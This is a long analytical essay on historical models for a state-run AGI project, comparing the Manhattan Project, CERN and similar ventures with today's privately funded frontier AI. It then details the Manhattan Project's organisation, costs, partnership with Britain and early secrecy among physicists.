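# CERN, the Manhattan Project and the Space Station as models for governing an AGI project

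## The proposed models and how frontier AI is built today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Private companies lead the effort to build it. Governments, researchers and some of the companies' executives have proposed that a state or group of states should build it instead, or at least govern the people who do. Anyone who takes such a proposal seriously soon has to ask which earlier project the new one should resemble.

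Four proposed models come up repeatedly. The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, runs on its member states' contributions under a treaty and publishes its results. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of states that jointly owned communications satellites and sold capacity on them. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states each supplied parts of the International Space Station, an orbiting laboratory. Three more cases help to check conclusions drawn from these four: the failed 1946 plan for an international authority over atomic energy; ITER, a fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France; and the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort that ended up racing a company.

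The same questions apply to each model: who decides and whether anyone can overrule them, who pays, who may know how the technology works, and who benefits once it does. The answers tend to depend on one another. A government that pays alone can decide alone and keep the results to itself, while partners who pay will want votes, contracts or knowledge in return. Someone who calls for "a CERN for AI" is therefore proposing CERN's answers to all of these questions, often while wanting only one of them.

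Public control of AI was in dispute by 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called the technology a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs. Adam Thierer had argued against government control in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or state ownership, and that the United States should reject them. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim proposed another precedent, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation created after Congress refused to lease a government dam to Henry Ford.

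### Who owns frontier AI and who pays for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers to improve the network's output. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training and running models requires hardware and processing, together called compute, which in practice means warehouses full of specialised chips.

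Companies build nearly all frontier AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

Spending has grown a great deal since. The four companies that spend the most on AI data centres are Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Their capital expenditure was $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). In spring 2026 they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). By the autumn, Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the year's total at close to $750 billion, with $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet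 collides with slowing growth in core businesses* (2026) puts Amazon's share at about $220 billion and Alphabet's at up to $205 billion. These totals probably include spending that has little to do with AI, such as the cost of Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the four companies now spend in weeks what the Manhattan Project cost in total, which was about $2 billion in wartime dollars, or a few tens of billions at today's prices.

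A public project that wanted to lead the field would have to match this spending or take over what it has bought. It would also have to compete for memory chips, fibre-optic cable, electric power and undeveloped land, all of which are in short supply, according to Mint. The leading developers often rent their computing from bigger firms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so it is counting on future revenue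 or investors to cover most of these commitments.

Private money has limits too. Business Standard argues that capital spending is now too high for even four very profitable companies to fund from their own earnings. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash in the quarter than it took in, and both it and Meta have turned to selling new shares. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in a single day after reporting these results. If investors lose patience, governments could bear part of the cost, whether or not anyone has planned a public project.

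Anyone can now buy shares in Anthropic, but few people can control it. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Each ordinary share carries one vote, but a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That share belongs to a company whose members are initially the seven founders. A trust of five people with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out these terms, and thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

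This charter is unusual, and other developers have their own arrangements, but it is common for a small group to make the major decisions. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likens the position of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She notes that a launch kills people directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does harm less directly, when other people put it to malicious use at scale. Both cases raise the worry of placing so much power in one person's hands, which would also apply to a government AI project that answered to a single official.

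### Speed, sale and copying

Public institutions are slow, so the speed of AI development matters to any plan for a public AGI project. Sales are one rough measure of that speed. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Thezvi puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which was more than in the whole first half but still counted as a slowdown.

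Revenue measures demand, though, and only loosely reflects what the systems can do. The latest claims about their abilities are dramatic and hard to check. In late November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, said he believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, then warned that "superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which reports both statements, describes the proof as unverified. Both men work for AI developers. Still, thezvi finds the same expectation in Anthropic's prospectus, where using AI to speed up AI research is the core of the business plan and the company claims that it will lose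 to rivals if it fails at this. Even if the developers are only half right, a treaty that took several years to negotiate would come into force in a field quite unlike the one its drafters had studied.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reprints a message from the day of the listing, in which Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. The two are compatible, since a company can hold back one doubtful system and still refuse to fall behind, but both leave the decision to slow down with Anthropic.

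The companies sell what they build to almost anybody. Anthropic charges mostly by use, and Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 over twelve months. Google's chief executive told analysts in April that its products put AI into the hands of billions of people daily, according to Business Standard, though that figure surely includes many people who only wanted to search for something. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had one customer. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear technology has no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

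AI has uses across the whole economy. Anthropic's prospectus effectively puts its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025, according to Mint. The figure is meant to attract investors, but it gives a sense of how broad the question of who benefits is, since that includes both the profits and the wages of people whose work the models can do. The same breadth makes AI dual-use (having both civilian and military uses) to an unusual degree. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps chemists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. Nuclear power has a rough line between civilian and military use, because a reactor can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but Klyman and Piliero see no such line inside an AI model.

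AI models can also be copied. A company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights, by running the model on its own computers and sending customers only the answers. But many developers choose to publish their weights, and Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can then stop the weights from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove a published model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. When Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024, many models one generation behind the frontier were free to download.

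Someone who steals a frontier model's weights needs only the computers to run it, which are expensive but on general sale, whereas someone who stole the design of an atomic bomb still had to produce the uranium or plutonium. For an AI project, the question of "who may know" therefore splits into who may use the model and who may hold its weights. A project could let many people use the model while guarding the weights closely.

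### What scholars do with nuclear history

Most of the thinking about precedents for AI has concerned nuclear weapons. Researchers at Cambridge have listed 55 analogies for AI, and according to Gibbons the nuclear one dominates. That makes it the best test of how useful historical comparisons are for thinking about AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the scholarly part of this literature, covering 43 works. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation", "CERN" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs of weapons work). From the results and their reference lists, she kept English-language works mainly about AI risk or governance that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded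 works that discussed the analogy without properly engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

Those rules would have made it hard to include an essay arguing that we can learn nothing from nuclear history. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but rather weak evidence of how often it misleads them.

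Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at governing the bomb, when physicists could see where their research was leading and argued over whether to keep it secret. Another covers international security. It includes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. In the model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

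A large group of works concerns international institutions and agreements, especially an "IAEA for AI". Hatz finds more doubt than enthusiasm in these works, because software is harder to inspect than uranium and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Baker is more hopeful, provided that inspectors focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in time. The remaining works look at safety regulation within one country and borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, such as the requirement that an operator show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed threshold. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic.

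Most of these papers are about how to control a dangerous technology, and few cover how to organise building one, which a government with an AGI project would need to know first.

Her main argument is that three uses of the analogy do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being closely alike. One is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from seizing dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Borrowing a developed theory forces an author to say where the new case differs from the old one.

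Nuclear history also offers warnings. Several authors conclude from the failed 1946 plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. According to Hatz, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy will not give AI developers much of a lead, so they should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson, one that comes from the differences between the two fields.

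The last use is to widen the range of policies people will consider. Statesmen once seriously discussed handing all dangerous atomic activity to an international body, so comparably bold proposals for AI are less embarrassing to raise.

Hatz is persuasive on the warnings, but the other two uses, widening the imagination and supplying concepts, carry more risk than she allows. A precedent that helps people imagine a world authority can also help them imagine a crash programme. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. Borrowed concepts also bring habits of thought with them. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that uncritically equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack could reproduce the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most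 dangerous dynamics of the arms race. A strategist who describes AI in the language of deterrence may start to see a contest between two powers and overlook the dozens of companies and several hundred million customers involved.

### Where the comparison breaks

The critics agree on most of the differences. Industry leads AI development, the technology is general-purpose, and software spreads easily. Hatz adds the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of verifying what anyone is doing with it, and disagreement about the danger. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI has had no comparable event, and governments that disagree about whether a risk exists are unlikely to surrender much sovereignty to contain it.

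The critics disagree about compute. Klyman and Piliero consider it the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear technology, because both need scarce physical inputs, and in 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of AI computing. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, competitors will catch up in time, and better algorithms can substitute for some of the hardware.

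The disagreement narrows once the purpose of control is specified. Keeping useful AI from everyone else looks hopeless if a model slightly behind the frontier will serve most purposes. But spending of $750 billion a year suggests that very few organisations could stay at the frontier. A government considering its own project can therefore learn more from the concentration of compute about who could take part than about whom it could keep out.

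AI Frontiers also argues that AI gives countries a different kind of advantage from nuclear weapons. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude old one changes how its neighbours treat it. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, where a better version brings a somewhat greater advantage. If that holds, there is less reason to race to be first, and members of a shared project give up less by joining. But the article allows that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting lead, an idea it fairly calls ambiguous and unproven. That possibility is why many people want a state project, so the objection is weakest against the case that matters most to advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI.

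*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) grants that no precedent fits perfectly but argues for relying mainly on nuclear arms control, because the stakes are comparable, AI researchers already share the vocabulary, and no other field has as long a record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify. That record is a good reason to use nuclear history to study agreements between enemies, but it doesn't particularly help someone deciding how to fund a laboratory or share its results.

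Much of the criticism has a narrower target than it first appears. AI Frontiers criticizes the export-control system that grew up after 1945 to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Even if this criticism is right, an AGI project could still learn from how the Manhattan Project managed its contractors or how CERN divides its costs. Fewer differences matter for a project to build something. In 1942 no company was selling atomic energy, so the American government could create the enterprise from nothing, while a government that starts on AGI now must buy out, hire or compete with firms already ahead of it. AGI would also have paying customers from the first day, and of the usual models only Intelsat, which sold satellite capacity, had to deal with anything like that.

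### Few cases and no reruns

Even a well-chosen precedent leaves problems of method, and Hatz takes two from works in her review. Ord observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the 1940s with open laboratories, or with half the money, to see whether the bomb is still built by 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1946 plan, point out that they have a single case and that the historical record may be biased. For secret weapons programmes, some of the bias probably comes from papers that stayed classified for decades and memoirs by people with reputations to protect.

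Adding cases helps less than one might hope, because the few large projects available differ from one another in dozens of ways. CERN is open, rests on a treaty, studies questions with little commercial value and developed among allies, and we can't tell from studying CERN alone which of these made it last. People also propose famous successes as models, so the precedents include few projects that had the same design and failed. That is one reason to look closely at the atomic authority that was never created.

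*Analysis of key AI analogies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post covering seven comparisons from aliens to the Industrial Revolution, argues that no precedent matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. It also argues that relying on a single precedent leads to blind spots and overconfidence. Hatz adds that as AI has developed, scholars have shifted their attention from the physicists of the 1940s towards the later history of treaties and inspection, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than anyone can publish on it.

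A past project can show that an arrangement is possible. It can also show how the arrangement worked or failed, including why the partners signed, what happened when one of them stopped paying, and how a secret got out. These lessons apply to a new project when the conditions behind them hold again, and general resemblance between the technologies matters much less. CERN could publish everything partly because its results had no buyers and no obvious military use. The same would plainly not be true of an AGI project's model weights today, so the project could not publish everything as CERN did.

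## The Manhattan Project: organisation, funding and the British partnership

The American government built up its atomic bomb project in small steps over about three years, and scientists took most of the early steps. In October 1939, months after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and release energy, President Roosevelt appointed a committee to investigate. The committee's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000. According to the Department of Energy's official short history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), university laboratories did most of the research in those years and private foundations paid for most of it.

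### From university laboratories to the Army

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, wanted the government to organise science for war. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the uranium committee and dropped its military members. A year later Bush became head of a new Office of Scientific Research and Development, reporting directly to Roosevelt, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, took over the National Defense Research Committee.

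Bush needed evidence that a bomb could affect the war, and two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, failed to supply it. A British group codenamed the MAUD Committee then provided that evidence, estimating that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction, would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back before producing anything. Roosevelt kept broad policy within a small Top Policy Group: Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

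Production required enormous construction sites, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to run. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942), Roosevelt accepted the project's transfer to the War Department as long as Bush was certain of "absolute secrecy" there. By the summer of 1942, Bush had arranged for the Corps to handle engineering, materials and sites with $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. The scientists kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

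The arrangement worked badly at first. Colonel James C. Marshall, the Army's first choice to lead it, set up headquarters in New York, which gave the Manhattan Engineer District its name. The scientists wanted to buy a site in Tennessee at once, but Marshall delayed, and nobody had the job of settling such disputes. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and secured the project a higher priority for scarce materials (Department of Energy, *Groves and the MED*).

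Bush and Stimson also created a Military Policy Committee above Groves, with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. It oversaw the weapon's development and manufacture and the plans for its use, while Groves ran the project. The committee's members reported to the Top Policy Group, and the president could overrule everyone. This structure let Groves get decisions quickly. It also meant that fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

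In the summer of 1941 the American reviewers could promise no immediate use for uranium, and without the MAUD report the work might have stayed in the universities for much longer. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942, when workers were already preparing the Tennessee site. The Department of Energy calls his decision inevitable after the smaller ones before it, but that is easier to say knowing that the project succeeded.

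Groves hired companies to build and run the plants. The chemical firm DuPont took on the plutonium work after warning him that nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work and that it thought mass production by 1945 unlikely. The engineering firm Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Universities supplied the science. Columbia worked on gaseous diffusion, Berkeley on electromagnetic separation and Chicago on reactors. The Chicago scientists were disappointed to learn that a private firm would take over the production plants. From spring 1943, Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

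The contracts put nearly all the risk on the government. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (December 1942, National Security Archive), the Military Policy Committee asked Roosevelt to let the Army pay contractors' full costs and cover any loss or injury claim. The report mentioned a very slight chance that an accident at the plutonium plant would destroy all life over a large area, a risk that no company could have insured. The government also took the rights to inventions that scientists made under Bush's research contracts.

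### Two billion dollars, mostly for factories

The project cost about $1.9 billion to the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, based on the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the equivalent today is somewhere above $40 billion, though other ways of adjusting for inflation give lower figures.

| Where the money went | Millions of dollars at the time | Share |
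|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

The two sites that made fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb, took more than four-fifths of the money. Los Alamos, where most popular accounts are set, took 4%, though its physics was indispensable. Data centres dominate AI companies' spending now much as those factories dominated the project's. The workforce peaked at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand, and no more than a couple of thousand of them worked on the Los Alamos side. Planners had expected the town of Oak Ridge to house about 13,000 people, but within months they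 raised their estimate to more than 40,000.

Almost nobody in Congress knew what this money was for. According to Wellerstein, Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early funds therefore came from money the president could spend at his discretion. Officials rebuffed members of Congress who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the matter on the House floor unless officials explained it, but eventually backed down. In the end the administration told a small group of legislators about the project, and they approved further requests and kept their colleagues quiet.

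The war made the Manhattan Project much easier to fund, because a sum that would have caused an uproar in 1938 could go unnoticed in the budget of 1944. Brookings puts the whole American war effort at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, of which the bomb took around 0.6%. The country spent three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

Secrecy also removed the usual check on costs. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee estimated the cost at $400 million, but warned that nobody could know the real figure even approximately. The final cost was nearly five times as much, and Groves never had to defend the increase in public. The Department of Energy counts this as an advantage, because he could make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. It did help a project racing to a deadline, but it also left the people building the bomb to judge whether it was still worth the cost.

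### Paying for several routes at once

Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it means exploiting a tiny difference in mass. By 1942 the scientists had three serious methods. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more readily. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. A fourth route avoided this separation by using a reactor, then called a pile, to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element.

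In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not tell which of four routes to fissile material would work best, so they recommended pushing all four towards production. The Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge in November because its parts failed so often. Groves and the committee took the other three directly to full scale, mostly skipping the pilot plants in which engineers normally find a new process's faults.

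If, for illustration, each of three routes had an even chance of delivering enough material by 1945, and their troubles were unrelated, backing one would have given a 50% chance of success and backing all three 87.5%. With all three, the project would have failed only if every route failed. Trying them in turn would have been cheaper, but a team that found in 1944 that its method did not work would have had no time to build another plant.

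The experts ranked the methods poorly enough to justify the expense of pursuing several at once. The MAUD Committee had dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method and recommended gaseous diffusion. An engineering panel under Warren Lewis of MIT also put diffusion first in late 1942. It thought the electromagnetic process would need at least 22,000 separating cells to make a kilogram a day, so it wanted only a small electromagnetic plant to supply enriched samples quickly. Conant disagreed because he thought the electromagnetic method was the only one that might, if all went well, yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944, and he and the panel settled on a compromise. Then the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, ran into severe trouble because nobody could make a satisfactory barrier. In 1943 the project's leaders cut the plant's target from fully enriched uranium to about 50% enrichment,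 and by early 1944 even that was unattainable.

The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, also had problems. Its magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Groves shut the line down in December 1943 after the first magnet coils shorted out, and the first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Some of this trouble came from skipping the pilot plant. In December 1942 the committee had planned a $10 million plant, but by the end of 1945 Y-12 had cost $478 million to build and run.

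Groves concluded that he would have to combine the processes. He built a plant for thermal diffusion, which the uranium committee had considered and set aside in 1940, for about $16 million. The plant's slightly enriched uranium gave the other plants a better starting material. K-25 then enriched uranium further, and Y-12 finished it for the Hiroshima bomb. Two of these methods contributed to the bomb although neither could have produced one in time on its own. Hanford's reactors made the plutonium for the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb. The heavy water plants were built in case graphite, the material that slows neutrons in the Hanford reactors, proved unsuitable.

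With hindsight, the plutonium route alone would have produced a tested bomb just as soon and saved more than $1 billion of spending at Oak Ridge. But its own contractor doubted that it would deliver by 1945. The strategy of paying for every plausible route also depended on a mistaken fear. The Military Policy Committee thought Germany might be six months to a year ahead, while admitting that it had almost no real information, and Germany never launched a full production programme. That strategy makes sense when delay would be disastrous and money is plentiful. The centrifuge, which the project dropped in 1942, now enriches most of the world's uranium, so an emergency project's choices are a poor guide to which technology is best in the long run.

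### Britain and Canada as junior partners

Britain had early scientific knowledge but could not build the plants needed to make a bomb. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, credits a six-page memorandum written in March 1940 by two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, with letting British scientists deal with the Americans as equals. According to Brown's history of nuclear cooperation between the two countries, the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, told Churchill that building the plants in Britain was out of the question in wartime.

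British and American scientists shared their research freely at first. In mid-1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share everything, but they put nothing in writing. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), this allowed the Americans running the project to be unaware of the agreement, or to pretend they were.

Conant wanted to end most of the exchange with Britain before the Army built its plants. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes his letter of 14 December 1942, in which he started from the premise that allies share military secrets only to help win the war they are fighting. Because Britain had no plans to produce fissile material during the war, he argued, telling the British how to do so would not help the war effort and would make secrecy harder to keep. Conant and Bush also suspected that Britain was thinking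 of postwar science and commerce.

The Military Policy Committee repeated Conant's reasoning a day later, in places word for word. It set out three choices for the president: stop all exchange, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use immediately. It recommended the third. The British would learn nothing about the electromagnetic method or bomb design, and only basic science about plutonium, though they could still work with the American firms on diffusion. The committee also assessed how much the junior partners could harm the project by retaliating. Canada might withhold heavy water and uranium ore. Losing the heavy water would slow the American programme but not cripple it, and the committee was less sure about the effect of losing the ore.

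The exchange of information between Britain and the United States broke down. In February 1943, Churchill complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (Churchill, 1943) that the War Department wanted news of British experiments while refusing to give any about its own. He pressed the point for months, and his standing with Roosevelt eventually restored the exchange after his officials had failed to do so.

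Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It bound each country never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). In return, Britain accepted that the American president would decide its share of any industrial or commercial advantages after the war, because the United States was bearing most of the expense.

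A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian was to agree the work programme, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. The agreement contains no voting rule, and the governments controlled the committee, so Britain could not outvote or compel anyone. Canada did not sign the agreement but got a seat because Churchill suggested it, as a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) shows.

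The rules on information were weakest for the design and operation of big plants, where most of the money went. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange ideas fully, but information about the plants would be shared under "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee approved as necessary for speed. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Robert Norris argues that this wording gave Groves all he needed to withhold information. The British hardly saw Hanford, which their leading physicist, James Chadwick, visited once. Groves also withheld most American information from the Canadian laboratories. But the British team at Los Alamos made major contributions and learned a good deal about plutonium there.

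In July 1945, when American preparations were nearly complete, Britain formally consented to using the bomb on Japan. A refusal would have been extraordinary by then, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the consent rule could have stopped an American president who disagreed.

### The Atomic Energy Act and the end of the partnership

After the war Britain had to rely on personal promises. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In November 1945 Truman, now president, signed a new statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers that promised "full and effective" cooperation. Britain then asked for help with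 reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, sets out the exchange. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain had earned the information by giving up atomic work at home for the common project, but he had no way to enforce that claim.

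Congress meanwhile wrote a law that made sharing harder still. Legislators rejected a first bill, which the Army supported, because it gave the military too much power. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the atomic programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The scientists got the civilian control they had campaigned for, but not the openness that many of them also wanted. An early draft called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The final version replaced the section on spreading information with one on controlling it.

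The Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". As written, the definition even covers an idea that a private scientist has without any government help.

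The Act effectively ended the wartime exchange. Roosevelt and Churchill had signed the Quebec Agreement in secret and never submitted it to Congress. This let Roosevelt commit to the exchange quickly, but it also meant that few of the legislators who passed the Act knew they were overriding his promise.

Britain's best remaining asset was uranium ore. Under an interim deal of July 1946 it received half of all new supplies, more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. Most of the American aims that Arneson lists for the reopened talks of late 1947 concerned ore. The resulting settlement of January 1948 gave the Americans most of the available uranium and gave Britain information exchange in nine agreed areas, within the limits of American law. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with its consent rule. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) loosened the Act slightly, allowing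 some Restricted Data to go to other countries under certain conditions.

Britain did best when it had something the Americans still needed, such as the early theory or the ore, and much worse when it relied on gratitude or a vague promise. A more precise agreement, ratified by Congress, would have been harder to ignore. But ratification would have meant revealing the project, and the Americans had little reason to offer better terms to a partner they could do without. Turchetti adds that the wartime agreements caused disputes over what to share, which made officials less willing to share more.

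Britain kept the experience of the people it had sent. William Penney, one of its physicists at Los Alamos, led the team that built the first British bomb, which exploded off the Australian coast in October 1952.

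## The Manhattan Project: secrecy, espionage and the scientists' influence

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom gave off two neutrons when struck by one, each of those two could strike another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Szilard did not know which element might do this, but he could already imagine a bomb that used it. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret.

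When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject until they knew whether it was, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" to the idea.

### The physicists' own censorship

Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication basic to science. In March, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium does release neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, then outvoted Fermi, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. But a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had made the same discovery and just published it in *Nature*.

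Nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard's friends quickly organised a pact to keep that number secret. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr of Copenhagen went along, though he doubted it would work.

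Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he expected German and Soviet physicists to learn the results anyway. He also feared losing credit to others, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the pact, since Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. An American news release had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had announced the neutrons. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

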